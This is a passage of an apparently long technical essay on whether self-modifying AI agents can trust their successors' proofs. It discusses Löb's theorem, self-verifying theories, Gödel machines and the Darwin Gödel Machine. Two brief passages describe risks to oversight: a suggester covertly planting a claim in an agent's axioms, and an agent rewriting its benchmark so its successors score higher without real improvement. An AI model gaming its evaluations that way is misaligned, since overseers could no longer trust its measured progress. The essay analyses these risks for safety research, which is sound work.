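This is compatible with Gödel's second theorem because the selector draws on more and more of PA's infinitely many axioms. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) shows that if some finite list of axioms were enough for all the selector's outputs, PA would prove Con(PA). Artemov concludes that the theorem rules out only selector proofs confined to such a list.

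One reply is that Con(PA) already means what we want it to mean. In the intended interpretation, its variable ranges over the natural numbers, so Con(PA) is true exactly when PA has no proof of 0 = 1. The extra elements in other models help explain why PA cannot prove Con(PA), but they don't change what it means in the intended interpretation.

A message on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, *Provability of Consistency*, defends the traditional reading by arguing that a formal proof of Con(PA) could mimic any finitistic proof that PA is consistent. Artemov rejects this premise and offers his own proof as a counterexample. But in his case PA proves "for every x, PA has a proof of C(x)". Deriving "for every x, C(x)" from this requires reflection for proofs in general, which PA lacks. Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, in effect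 confirms the importance of this step. When he formalizes "every statement in the series is true" as a sentence of PA, PA proves it equivalent to Con(PA).

So the disagreement is largely about whether a proof that every C(n) has a proof should count as a proof of consistency. Gadsby declines to take a side. For an agent, the more practical question is whether a selector proof gives it any reason to trust T.

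### Whether a selector proof can reassure an agent

A much cruder selector also meets the formal definition. Given n, it checks whether n encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. If not, it writes out the check as a proof of C(n), where C(n) is now about T. If n encodes such a proof, the selector adds a few lines to that proof to derive C(n) from 0 = 1 by explosion. Grobner shows that T can verify this selector whether or not T is consistent.

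Artemov describes the same trick and calls its output in the second case a "fake proof". He requires the selector to come from a genuine informal argument that no derivation contains a contradiction. In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) admits that formal syntax alone cannot separate natural encodings from contrived ones. He replies that Gödel's theorem needs a similar informal judgement to rule out doctored versions of Con(PA). That is a fair reply to a logician, but it is less help to the valve agent, whose proof checker examines only syntax.

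Artemov's own selector has the same weakness. He extends his construction to every theory T in the language of arithmetic that contains PA, whether or not T is consistent. If T is inconsistent and D is a real proof of 0 = 1, the selector takes D and returns a valid proof in T that D is not a proof of 0 = 1. The theory U also has a selector proof of its own consistency, even though it proves not-Con(U).

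Artemov answers that the informal argument establishes consistency, and that this argument fails if T is inconsistent. Formalizing it in T only shows that it used no assumptions from outside T. In the 2024 paper he says that the value of such a proof depends on how much we already trust T. Someone who accepts the axioms of PA as true learns from such a proof that an argument for PA's consistency need not go beyond PA. But an agent that suspects that two of its axioms about the valve conflict doubts T itself, and the selector proof takes T for granted.

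Artemov nevertheless claims in his 2026 paper that his result removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying AI. This seems too strong. An agent that already has a derivation can check whether its last line is 0 = 1, and a proof from the selector adds nothing to that check. To rely on derivations it hasn't seen, such as a successor's, the agent needs reflection, and Grobner states that selector proofs yield neither general reflection nor Con(T).

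Gadsby's results explain why the self-certificate is so easy to obtain, and suggest a better use for selector proofs. T has a selector proof that a theory W is consistent exactly when T proves "if Con(T), then Con(W)", a result he traces to Aleksandar Ignjatović. When W is T itself, this is "if Con(T), then Con(T)", which every theory proves. But a selector proof can be informative if W is a different theory. An agent considering replacing T with W could ask for a selector proof of W's consistency, to make sure that the change will not introduce a contradiction unless T already had one.

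The agent should require a verifier in a weaker theory that it has independent reason to trust, such as PA, rather than in T. If T proves not-Con(T), as U proves not-Con(U), then T proves "if Con(T), then Con(W)" for every W, including the inconsistent ones. A verifier in PA avoids this problem as long as PA is Σ1-sound. But Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed that PA has no selector proof that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, so an agent that reasons in PA cannot use this method to justify adding Con(PA) as an axiom.

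## Theories that do prove their own consistency, and what they give up

We can easily write down a theory that proves its own consistency by adding this axiom to any theory T: "no contradiction follows from the axioms of T together with this sentence". Such a sentence exists by the diagonal lemma, which also gave us G in the proof of Löb's theorem. *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (Willard, 2001) attributes the idea to the logician Stephen Kleene. The enlarged theory, which we will call K, proves its own consistency in one line by citing the new axiom.

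If T extends PA, however, K is inconsistent even if T is sound. The new axiom amounts to Con(K), so K proves Con(K), and by Gödel's second theorem only an inconsistent theory of this strength can do that. Adding Con(T) to a sound T would give a consistent theory, because Con(T) is only about the axioms of T, whereas Kleene's sentence is also about itself.

Logicians have found two ways around this. Dan Willard weakened arithmetic until Kleene's axiom could be added without causing a contradiction. J. Barkley Rosser and Solomon Feferman kept arithmetic as it was and changed the definition of a proof.

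### Arithmetic without multiplication

Weakening induction does not let a theory prove its own consistency. Robinson arithmetic is roughly PA without induction, and Pianigiani (2025) notes in *Second incompleteness theorem* that it meets only the first of the three derivability conditions, so the usual proof of Gödel's theorem fails for it. But Pudlák proved that no consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic and has a checkable set of axioms can prove its own consistency.

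Willard gives up the assumption that arithmetical operations always have a result. PA proves that multiplication is total, meaning that for all x and y there is a z with x × y = z. Willard's basic operations are subtraction, division and a few others whose results never exceed the largest input. His theories express multiplication only as a relation between three numbers, using division. They can prove that 6 × 7 = 42, but not that every pair of numbers has a product.

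Each of Willard's systems starts from an ordinary theory, such as PA. The system has a name for every number, axioms for the basic operations, an axiom scheme that implies suitable translations of all of PA's Π1 theorems, and one or more axioms in Kleene's style. (A Π1 sentence, such as "This program never halts", states that some finite check succeeds for every number.) Willard proves that the whole system is consistent if PA is.

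How much a theory has to give up depends on the kind of proof it reasons about. Ordinary proofs can use modus ponens. A tableau proof of φ starts from not-φ and breaks statements into their parts, branching where there are alternatives, until every branch contains some statement and its negation. It has no modus ponens. Both kinds of proof yield the same theorems, but a tableau proof can be more than exponentially longer. Willard (2020), in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, sorts the known results by what a theory proves total:

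| Provably total operations | Kind of proof | Can the theory prove that it has no such proof of 0 = 1? |
|---|---|---|
| none, not even x + 1 | ordinary | some theories can (Willard) |
| x + 1 | ordinary | no natural theory can (Pudlák, Solovay) |
| x + 1 and x + y | tableau | some theories can (Willard) |
| x + 1, x + y and x × y | tableau | most theories cannot (Willard, building on Adamowicz and Zbierski) |

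The theories that keep addition can prove that they have no tableau proof of 0 = 1. It follows that they have no ordinary proof of it either, since both kinds of proof yield the same theorems, but the theories cannot prove this last step. If they could, they would contradict a result that Robert Solovay shared privately with Willard in 1994, which extends Pudlák's.

### Why a shortage of numbers helps

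Willard's system for ordinary proofs, ISREF, has a trust axiom for every sentence φ. For each number n that has a successor, the axiom states that if φ has a proof that mentions no number above n, then φ is true when its variables range only over the numbers from 0 to n.

To prove ISREF consistent, suppose that some trust axiom is false, and let n be the smallest number for which one fails. Then some sentence φ has a proof that mentions no number above n, yet φ is false in the small world that contains only the numbers from 0 to n. One of the axioms in that proof must also be false in the small world. The arithmetical axioms are true universal claims about operations whose results never exceed their inputs, so they stay true when we remove all numbers above n. The false axiom must therefore be another trust axiom. Only numbers below n have successors in the small world, so this axiom fails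 for a number smaller than n, which contradicts the choice of n.

The argument fails if the theory also has the axiom "every number has a successor", because that axiom is false in every small world. Solovay's result shows that no other argument can replace it.

ISREF still meets the first derivability condition, because whenever φ has a proof, ISREF can name that proof and check it. The usual arguments for the other two conditions build a longer proof from a given one, but ISREF cannot prove that a number large enough to encode the longer proof exists. At least one of these two conditions must fail, or Gödel's theorem would apply.

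With tableau proofs, a self-verifying theory can keep addition but not multiplication, and Willard traces the difference to how fast the two operations produce large numbers. Doubling 2 ten times gives 2^11, which has 12 binary digits. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2^1024, which has 1,025. Gödel's argument requires a number that encodes a text containing the number's own definition. Repeated squaring produces numbers with far more digits than their definitions have lines, which is enough to encode such a text. Repeated doubling adds only one digit per line of the definition, which is too few to encode the line.

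### How close the limits are

Willard's impossibility results leave little room for improving these systems. Suppose we let tableau proofs use every statement of the form "φ or not-φ" as an axiom. These statements are already theorems, but having them as axioms shortens proofs. To derive ψ from φ and "if φ, then ψ", a tableau can now branch on "φ or not-φ" and put one of the two existing proofs under each branch. The new proof is about as long as the two old ones together, as it would be with modus ponens. Willard shows that this change makes the system inconsistent, because its consistency axiom now covers the shorter proofs as well.

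Reflection has a similar limit. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if □φ, then φ" only for sentences φ that it already proves. ISREF proves its own version for every Σ1 sentence, such as "this program halts". For other sentences it proves a restricted version: if φ has a proof, then φ holds with its universal claims limited to the numbers up to x, provided that some number is larger than x + 1. Willard calls such an x "tangible". He also proves that no consistent theory with PA's Π1 theorems can have unrestricted reflection for all Π1 sentences, even if it cannot prove that x + 1 always exists.

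The restriction limits an agent less than one might expect. ISREF has a name for every number, so for each particular number, it can prove that the number is tangible. Suppose a parent agent using ISREF learns that its successor, which uses the same theory, has proved that the pressure will stay below 5 bar in every future minute. The parent can conclude that the pressure will stay below 5 bar for the next billion minutes, or for any other number of minutes it can name, but not that it will do so for all future minutes.

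An agent that reasons mainly about a computer with fixed memory may also be able to do without provably total operations, since a 64-bit register, for example, has no value after its maximum. But the agent will often want to prove that every input of a certain kind leads to some output, and this is harder when its theory can't prove that the numbers involved exist.

Willard designed his consistency axioms specifically so that his theories would prove their own consistency. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (Pakhomov, 2019) gives a more natural example. The theory's axioms determine when two sets are equal, let us form the subset of a set's members that meet a condition, and arrange sets in levels. For each ordinary number n, there is also an axiom stating that n exists, but the theory cannot prove that every number has a successor. Any proof uses only finitely many of the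 axioms, and these are all true in some finite world of sets, so the proof cannot end in a contradiction. That finite world can be vastly larger than the proof, but Pakhomov shows that the theory can still prove its own consistency, for ordinary proofs and without a self-referring axiom.

None of these theorems is evidence that the theory is consistent. If PA were inconsistent, 0 = 1 would be one of its Π1 theorems, so Willard's systems based on PA would be inconsistent too. They would still prove their own consistency from the same axiom. The evidence comes from Willard's argument, made outside his systems, that they are consistent if PA is. He notes that PA can prove this conditional for the tableau systems, but that PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot use the conditional to prove theirs.

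### Rosser's rule

*Peano's Smart Children* (Visser 1989) studies theories that keep all of PA's axioms but have consistency built into their definition of proof. Under the oldest such definition, Rosser's from 1936, a proof of φ counts only if there is no shorter proof of not-φ.

Suppose the valve agent's theory consists of arithmetic and five axioms about the tank. We write S for Safe(open), ¬ for "not" and → for "if ..., then".

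1. L (the pressure is low)
2. L → S
3. B (the outlet is blocked)
4. B → ¬S
5. K (the tank is made of steel)

The axioms are inconsistent. The proof of S is "L, L → S, S", which has five symbols, not counting the commas. The proof of ¬S is "B, B → ¬S, ¬S", which has seven. Under Rosser's rule S therefore counts as proved and ¬S does not, and the only reason is two extra negation signs. (This takes S as the negation of ¬S. If the rule looked for ¬¬S instead, which has a longer proof, S and ¬S would both count. Visser describes a variant by Georg Kreisel that prevents this.)

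The two axioms B and B → ¬S both count, because each has a one-line proof and any proof of its negation is longer. But ¬S, which follows from them by modus ponens, doesn't count, so the second derivability condition fails in this example.

Other versions of Rosser's rule preserve modus ponens. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) reports that Bernardi and Montagna found Rosser predicates that meet the second condition, and that Arai found some that meet the second and others that meet the third. No Rosser predicate can meet both. *Provability interpretation of non-normal modal logics having neighborhood semantics* (2025) notes that PA proves its own consistency when this is stated with any Rosser predicate, but that no consistent theory can prove its own consistency when this is stated with a predicate that meets both conditions.

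Pianigiani sets out the proof, which is simple. T has a short proof of ¬(0 = 1). T can check every string up to that length and confirm that none is a proof of 0 = 1. Any proof of 0 = 1 must then be longer, so it doesn't count. The argument doesn't cover what longer proofs might contain, including the contradiction about the valve.

Rosser's rule also does not protect the agent from explosion. From S and ¬S the agent can derive both Safe(shut) and ¬Safe(shut). The derivation of ¬Safe(shut) is longer because it has extra negation signs, so Safe(shut) counts as proved. The same is true of any other action that the axioms do not mention. Visser shows that under several versions of the rule, including Bernardi and Montagna's, if a theory is inconsistent, then for each φ either φ or ¬φ counts as proved.

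### Feferman's rule

Feferman's rule removes axioms instead of individual proofs. The axioms are put in a fixed order, and an axiom counts only if it is consistent with all the earlier axioms taken together.

Of the five tank axioms, in the order above, the first three are consistent, so they count. Adding axiom 4 makes them inconsistent, so axiom 4 does not count. Nothing is wrong with axiom 5, but it does not count either because it comes after a contradiction. The agent is left with L, L → S and B. It can prove S, but it can no longer prove ¬S or Safe(shut).

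The order of the axioms determines which of them survive. If the designers had put B, B → ¬S and L first, in that order, the axioms L → S and K would have dropped out, and the agent would have proved ¬S. The designers could therefore put the axioms they trust most, such as those of arithmetic, at the top of the list and sensor readings at the bottom.

Visser also describes Feferman's rule as a procedure by which a theory corrects itself. The agent starts with all its axioms and lists proofs one after another. When it finds a proof of a contradiction, it identifies the latest axiom in the order that the proof uses. It crosses out every proof that uses this axiom or a later one, and stops using those axioms. It repeats this whenever it finds another contradiction. Each correction moves the cut-off to an earlier axiom, so there can be only finitely many. Visser calls a proof stable if the agent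 never crosses it out, and the stable proofs are the ones that count under Feferman's rule.

PA can prove that this system is consistent. If every initial stretch of the axioms is consistent, then all the axioms count and no proof ends in a contradiction. Otherwise, there is a first axiom that makes the list inconsistent. Only the axioms before it count, and they are consistent because it was the first.

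Under Feferman's rule, no program can check whether a proof counts, because it would have to establish that a list of axioms is consistent, and a search for contradictions can never do that. Under Rosser's rule, a checker can search all the shorter strings for a proof of the negation, which takes exponentially long but does end. The third derivability condition fails under Feferman's rule for the same reason. "φ has a stable proof" is not a Σ1 sentence, so when it is true there may be no finite calculation that confirms it. Visser (2018), in *The Absorption Law or How to Kreisel a Hilbert-Bernays-Löb*, notes that Feferman's predicate for PA meets the other two conditions. It also meets a close relative of the third, since PA proves that every true Σ1 sentence is provable in Feferman's sense.

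### Why the theory cannot tell that nothing has changed

If PA is consistent, neither rule removes anything, so the corrected systems have the same theorems as PA. Every proof counts under Rosser's rule because no theorem's negation has a proof, and every axiom counts under Feferman's because every initial stretch of the axioms is consistent.

PA can prove this agreement only by assuming that PA is consistent. Suppose it could prove without that assumption that a statement has a corrected proof whenever it has an ordinary one. PA already proves that 0 = 1 has no corrected proof, so it would also prove that 0 = 1 has no ordinary proof. This is Con(PA), so by Gödel's second theorem PA would be inconsistent.

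Visser notes of Feferman's system that someone who knows everything PA proves, but not that PA is consistent, knows that each particular proof is stable but not that all proofs are. They know this about each proof because PA proves the consistency of each finite set of its own axioms. An agent in this position could defend any one of its proofs but not all of them together.

### What an agent gains from a corrected system

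A proof that the corrected system is consistent follows from the definition of a corrected proof, so, as with the doctored predicate described earlier, it is no evidence about the original axioms. Neither rule improves on the detector, because a Feferman agent also has to search for a contradiction and may wait just as long to find one.

A Feferman agent does gain a way to continue after its search finds a contradiction. An ordinary agent that discovers S and ¬S can either stop or continue with a theory that proves every action safe. A Feferman agent drops axioms 4 and 5 and continues with the remaining axioms. Later methods for changing axioms over time are designed to drop them more selectively.

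The agent still has to decide when to act. If it waits until it knows that a proof of Safe(open) is stable, it may wait forever, because knowing this requires establishing that the axioms involved are consistent. If it acts on a proof it has not yet crossed out, it may open the valve and later cross out the proof.

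## How self-trust can make a consistent agent inconsistent

Suppose the valve agent's proof checker takes an hour to check a long proof, and the suggester proposes a replacement that takes a minute. The replacement implements the same theory T. To install it, the agent needs a proof in T that doing so is safe. The natural argument has four steps:

1. Apart from its default, the successor performs an action a only if the new checker accepts a proof of Safe(a).
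2. The new checker accepts only real proofs in T. So if the successor performs a, then □Safe(a).
3. Whatever T proves is true. So if □Safe(a), then Safe(a).
4. The default is safe too, so everything the successor does is safe.

T can prove the first two steps by analysing the successor's code. Step 3 is the reflection schema. By Löb's theorem, T can prove the schema's instance for an action only if T already proves that the action is safe.

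The agent cannot do without step 3 by arguing that both checkers accept the same proofs and that the successor is therefore as safe as the agent is now. A faster checker gets through more proofs before a deadline, so the successor will sometimes act where the present agent would have run out of time and changed nothing. Those extra actions must also be safe, and the only reason to think they are is that T proves it.

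### Adding the missing step as an axiom

The designers believe step 3, so they might add it to the agent's axioms. Let T* be T plus the axiom "if □*φ, then φ" for each φ, where □* means provability in T* itself. The diagonal lemma lets these axioms refer to the theory they belong to, as it did for Kleene's axiom.

T* is inconsistent. Let G be a sentence that T* proves equivalent to "not □*G". Then T* proves each of these lines:

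1. If □*G, then G. (trust axiom)
2. If G, then not □*G. (choice of G)
3. Not □*G. (lines 1 and 2, since □*G would imply its own negation)
4. G. (line 3, choice of G)
5. □*G. (line 4, first derivability condition)

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. The proof doesn't use any axiom about the valve, so T* is inconsistent even if every axiom of T is true. It needs only one trust axiom and the first of the three derivability conditions, so weakening the arithmetic in T to something like Robinson arithmetic would not prevent the contradiction.

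The contradiction arises because the new axioms are about the theory that contains them. If T is sound, adding reflection only for the original T gives another sound theory. An agent that uses this larger theory can carry out step 3 for a successor that uses T, but not for one that uses the larger theory.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, described this difficulty as the Löbian obstacle. A tiling agent is one that approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. In simplified form, their set-up has two criteria:

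- The parent performs an action b only if its theory T proves "if I do b, the goal is achieved".
- The successor performs an action c only if its theory T′ proves "if I do c, the goal is achieved".

Let b be the action of building the successor. From the successor's code, the parent can prove that for every action c the successor performs, T′ proves that c achieves the goal. To satisfy its own criterion for b, the parent must prove that every such c achieves the goal. It would therefore have to infer that c achieves the goal from the fact that T′ proves it, and if T′ is T, Löb's theorem blocks this inference.

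The parent could skip this step if it knew in advance which actions the successor would take, because it could then look for a proof that each one achieves the goal. But a successor whose every action the parent can predict is hardly an improvement on the parent. Weaver (2013) notes in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* that the parent has to affirm the correctness of any judgement the successor might make, although it cannot even affirm the soundness of its own reasoning before the change.

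Limiting the length of proofs does not automatically remove the obstacle. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited resources in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Replacing provability with another notion does not always help either. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the theorem also holds in a logic where □ means "the agent knows", if that logic meets conditions like the ones Löb used.

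### Successors that get weaker

The parent can take the missing step if T proves reflection for T′. T then also proves Con(T′), so T′ would prove its own consistency if it contained all of T. If the successor's theory T′ is consistent, it must therefore lack at least one theorem of T.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a sequence of theories that shows how an agent's proof system can get weaker with each rewrite. T₀ is ZFC, and each Tₙ₊₁ adds to Tₙ the schema that whatever Tₙ proves is true. All these theories are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal (a certain very large infinite set). An agent that starts with T₇ can justify a successor that uses T₆, which can justify one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent is left with ZFC and cannot justify another rewrite in this way.

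Starting higher on the ladder only postpones the last rewrite. Let T_ω be the theory that contains every Tₙ. An agent with T_ω can justify a successor with any Tₙ, even T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, but choosing n fixes how many rewrites can follow. Ladders can extend further into the infinite ordinals, but the rewrites still run out because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

The agent also loses theorems as it moves to weaker theories. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster, which grows new ones. For each height, PA proves that any strategy eventually kills every hydra of that height, but it does not prove the single statement that this holds for all heights. PA together with reflection for PA does prove that statement. An agent that moves from this stronger theory to PA can therefore no longer prove that the game always ends.

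### A trust axiom for future versions

Fallenstein and Soares first give their agents an axiom that avoids this descent. The axiom states that, for every property φ and number n, if the successor's theory, T′, proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true. They then set T′ equal to T, so that the agent can keep its theory when it rewrites itself.

The axiom does what the designers want. The parent is comparing its fallback with an action that installs the successor, and its proof has three premises:

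- The expected utility of installing the successor depends on what the successor does after each possible observation, apart from a term for cases where the installed program no longer determines what happens.
- If the successor always used its own fallback, the result would be at least as good as the parent's fallback.
- After every observation, the successor's action is at least as good as the successor's fallback.

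The first two are assumptions about the environment. The third follows from the trust axiom. The successor either uses its fallback or has a proof in T′ that its action is at least as good, and by the axiom such proofs are right. The parent can therefore approve the successor without predicting its action.

When T′ is T, however, this is the self-referring schema from T*, so the theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares use Löb's theorem to show how this affects the agent. The third premise needs the trust axiom for the statement "this action is at least as good as the successor's fallback". Löb's theorem then gives a proof of that statement for every action and every observation. T therefore proves that no policy is worse than the fallback, so the successor can justify any action.

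Restricting the axiom to statements about safety would not solve this. Suppose the designers add only "if □Safe(a), then Safe(a)" for each action a, where □ again refers to the enlarged theory. By Löb's theorem, the enlarged theory proves Safe(a) for every a. If T has no axioms that conflict with these statements, the enlarged theory is consistent, and the detector will run forever without finding a contradiction. Meanwhile, the agent has valid proofs that opening the valve is safe and that shutting it is safe, so its safety proofs can't guide its choice.

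### Putting off a task forever

Fallenstein and Soares use an example they call the procrastination paradox to argue that real agents could run into these problems, which are not just tricks with self-referring sentences. An agent wants a button to be pressed at some time and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with the same code.

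The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or wait because it has proved that the button will be pressed anyway. The agent trusts the next version's proofs, so it concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases and that it may wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. Each version's only reason to expect that the button will be pressed is the next version's proof.

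An agent that uses plain ZFC, with pressing the button as its fallback, cannot conclude that its next version's proofs are right, so this argument for waiting fails and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox. They also report that almost the same paradox affects a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities in place of proofs. This is good evidence that the difficulty is not limited to formal proof, though two examples do not show how widely it applies.

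### When a true axiom causes the contradiction

T* is inconsistent because its trust axioms are about T* itself. An agent can also become inconsistent by adding a true consistency statement that is only about its old theory.

The theory U from earlier, PA + not-Con(PA), is consistent, so Con(U) is true. But U proves not-Con(U), so U + Con(U) is inconsistent. Suppose an agent that uses U learns from its designers that U is consistent and adds Con(U) as an axiom. The new axiom is true, but it makes the agent's system inconsistent, so the agent can now prove any statement, including that every action is safe.

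The fault was U's false axiom, not-Con(PA). No search could detect that the axiom was false, but, as with the rusted valve, combining it with a true statement produced a contradiction that a search can find. This may be an improvement for an agent that runs a detector and stops when it reports something, but it is much worse for one that keeps acting on proofs.

The contradiction can also come later. Let V be the other theory mentioned earlier, PA with the false axiom "PA proves not-Con(PA)". Since V does not prove its own inconsistency, V′ = V + Con(V) is consistent. An agent that tested V by adding Con(V) and looking for a contradiction would find none. But V′ proves Con(PA), since any contradiction in PA would also be one in V, and V′ proves that it has this proof. Using V's false axiom, V′ also proves that PA, and therefore V′ itself, proves not-Con(PA). So V′ proves that it is inconsistent.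 Adding Con(V′) therefore produces an inconsistent theory, even though Con(V′) is true.

### Adding consistency statements without harm

None of this happens if the starting theory is Σ1-sound. Suppose T is Σ1-sound and extends PA. Then T does not prove not-Con(T), so T + Con(T) is consistent. T + Con(T) is also Σ1-sound. If it proves that some program halts, then T proves "T is inconsistent or the program halts". This is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence, so it is true, and since T is consistent, the program halts.

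The step can therefore be repeated. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) sets up the sequence T, T + Con(T) and so on for a Σ1-sound T, where each theory is strictly stronger than the one before by Gödel's second theorem. In work published in 1939, Alan Turing introduced the idea of continuing this sequence past all the finite stages. The theory at stage ω contains all the earlier ones, stage ω + 1 adds the statement that this theory is consistent, and so on. If the axioms of T are true, so are all the axioms that a correctly defined sequence adds.

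From stage ω onwards, however, how we write the sequence down matters. Walsh (2021) explains in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* that we can state the consistency of an infinite collection of axioms in arithmetic only after choosing one of many possible descriptions of that collection. Turing showed that for every true Π1 sentence φ, some choice of description makes the theory at stage ω + 1 prove φ.

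A simplified version of the trick uses a program that lists the right axioms while checking φ for 0, 1, 2 and so on. If φ ever fails, the program adds 0 = 1 to its list. Since φ is true, this never happens, and the program lists exactly the right axioms. But PA can prove that if φ failed, the listed axioms would be inconsistent, so the statement that they are consistent implies φ. We could not know that the program lists the right axioms without already knowing φ, and Turing wrote that the theorem "as usual is of no value".

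A suggester could covertly add any Π1 claim, such as "this program never opens the valve", to an agent's theory by proposing the axiom that such a list is consistent. If the claim is false, the list contains 0 = 1, PA can prove that it does, and the new axiom makes the agent's theory inconsistent. Inspecting the axioms listed so far doesn't help, so the agent has to verify how the program that generates the list works.

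Solomon Feferman extended Turing's work in 1962 by adding reflection instead of consistency at each stage. With a form of reflection that covers all numbers at once, every true sentence of arithmetic becomes provable along some suitable sequence. Here too the result depends on the descriptions. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) explain in *Feferman's completeness theorem* that his proof uses descriptions we can recognise as correct only if we already know that the sentence being proved is true. They also point out that no single computable sequence can prove all true Π1 sentences, since it would then be a consistent theory with listable axioms that violates Gödel's first theorem.

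So the designers of a sound agent can strengthen its theory as many times as they like before starting it, but the agent cannot easily do the same using its own proofs. To adopt T + Con(T), it would have to show that acting on proofs in this stronger theory is safe, and it cannot yet show this even for T.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's self-rewriting machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which interacts with the environment, and a proof searcher. The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques rather than listing proofs directly. These programs build proofs by calling instructions such as "append the n-th axiom" or "apply this rule to these two theorems".

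The searcher divides its time among the techniques according to probabilities P(w) that the designers assign in advance. In phase i, it runs every technique w whose probability is at least 2^−i for up to 2^i × P(w) steps. If a technique w can produce the required proof in f steps, the searcher needs at most a constant multiple of f/P(w) steps to find it. This is slow if P(w) is tiny, but a successful rewrite can replace the searcher with a better one.

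A technique also writes a candidate program, called switchprog. The searcher stops when it has a proof of the target theorem, which states that at a given time t₁

*utility if the machine switches to switchprog > utility if it does not switch.*

The machine then waits until t₁ and hands control to switchprog, which may overwrite almost everything. The right-hand side includes the benefit of any better rewrite the machine would find later if it didn't switch, because it would go on searching. This is why Schmidhuber calls the rewrites globally optimal. He adds that a proof of the target theorem automatically covers all the later rewrites that the present one affects.

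His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and the machine doesn't have to prove this. But the target theorem is about what the machine and its replacement will do, and both will act on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Löbian obstacle therefore returns on both sides of the inequality. On the left, the machine cannot show that a new Gödel machine with the same axioms will make only good rewrites. On the right, it cannot rule out that its axioms are inconsistent and that continued searching would happen to find the best policy, so it can't prove that switching is strictly better.

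Schmidhuber expects some of these proofs to be easy. He suggests that doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher may be provably worth the negligible time it takes, whatever the exact utilities are. This has the same problem as the faster checker at the start of this section, because a faster search is an improvement only if the extra rewrites it finds are good.

Another of his examples is more convincing. In a simple environment, the machine earns the maximum reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its initial problem solver is in a long set-up phase that earns nothing. A short proof shows that the machine should start pressing now. Fallenstein and Soares's argument does not seem to apply here. No later policy can recover the reward lost by waiting, however the machine came to adopt it, so the proof doesn't need to assume that future proofs are right. Few realistic environments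 allow such a bound on what future behaviour could achieve.

Schmidhuber is not troubled by improvements that the machine cannot prove, since humans "cannot do much either" without a proof. His reply is fair for improvements that nobody can justify. In the Löbian case, however, the designers have a justification, which is that the axioms are true and so the theorems are too. They rely on this justification when they build the machine, but the machine cannot use it to build its successor. If they add it to the axioms as self-trust, the axioms become inconsistent and Schmidhuber's theorem no longer applies.

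### Benchmarks in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, drop the requirement of proof, which they consider impossible to meet in practice for most changes. Their system improves coding agents, programs that use a fixed, pretrained language model to write and edit code. It keeps an archive that starts with one agent. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, and that agent studies its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version on a coding benchmark and archives it if it can still edit code.

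Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The archive accepts versions that score worse than their parents, and the best agent's lineage on SWE-bench includes two such drops. A Gödel machine would not have made those changes, because it would have had no proof that they were improvements.

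This design removes the Löbian obstacle, because no agent has to prove anything about its successor. It also removes the danger of explosion, because there is no theory in which one contradiction would justify every change. But the system has no guarantee about cases it has not tested. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, compared with 30.7% on the full benchmark. Part of that difference is probably luck, since choosing the highest of many noisy scores tends to favour lucky agents. The best agent from the SWE-bench run, which had never been tested on Polyglot, scored 28.9% there, which suggests that much of the improvement is real.

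Zhang and colleagues state their key assumption that an agent that scores better on coding tasks is also better at improving itself. They also warn that changes which raise the score could introduce vulnerabilities the benchmark does not measure, and that repeated self-modification could amplify these vulnerabilities. This is the same kind of fault as the valve agent's jammed pressure sensor.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which approximates the original Gödel machine by guiding its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This measure comes closer to Schmidhuber's target theorem, which also counts the value of later rewrites, but the evidence is still a sample of test results.

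In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents cannot edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. If an agent could rewrite the benchmark, it could give its successors easier tasks, and their scores would rise without any improvement in their abilities. If every agent passed, the benchmark would be as useless as a proof checker that accepts every string.

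## Proposals that let an agent trust its successors without contradiction

An agent that uses T cannot prove in T that whatever T proves is true, and it becomes inconsistent if its designers add that claim as an axiom. Fallenstein and Soares write in *Vingean Reflection* (2015) that the first agent still needs to reason reliably about its future versions, even if they are far more intelligent than it is. Most of the proposals below replace the unprovable claim with a weaker one that is still strong enough for an agent to approve a successor.

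### Trust in the next theory only

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's first idea was to give each version of the agent its own theory. Version n uses Tₙ, which consists of PA and the reflection schema for Tₙ₊₁ ("if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ"). No theory includes the reflection schema for itself. The sequence of theories in the previous section went down to ZFC and ended there, but here the indices increase, so there is always a next theory.

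In this simple form the idea fails. Let Y be the sentence "at least one theory in the series is consistent".

1. Suppose that Y is true, and let Tₙ be a consistent theory in the series.
2. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent (this is reflection for 0 = 1), so Tₙ proves Y.
3. Tₙ therefore proves everything that PA + Y proves. Since Tₙ is consistent, so is PA + Y.

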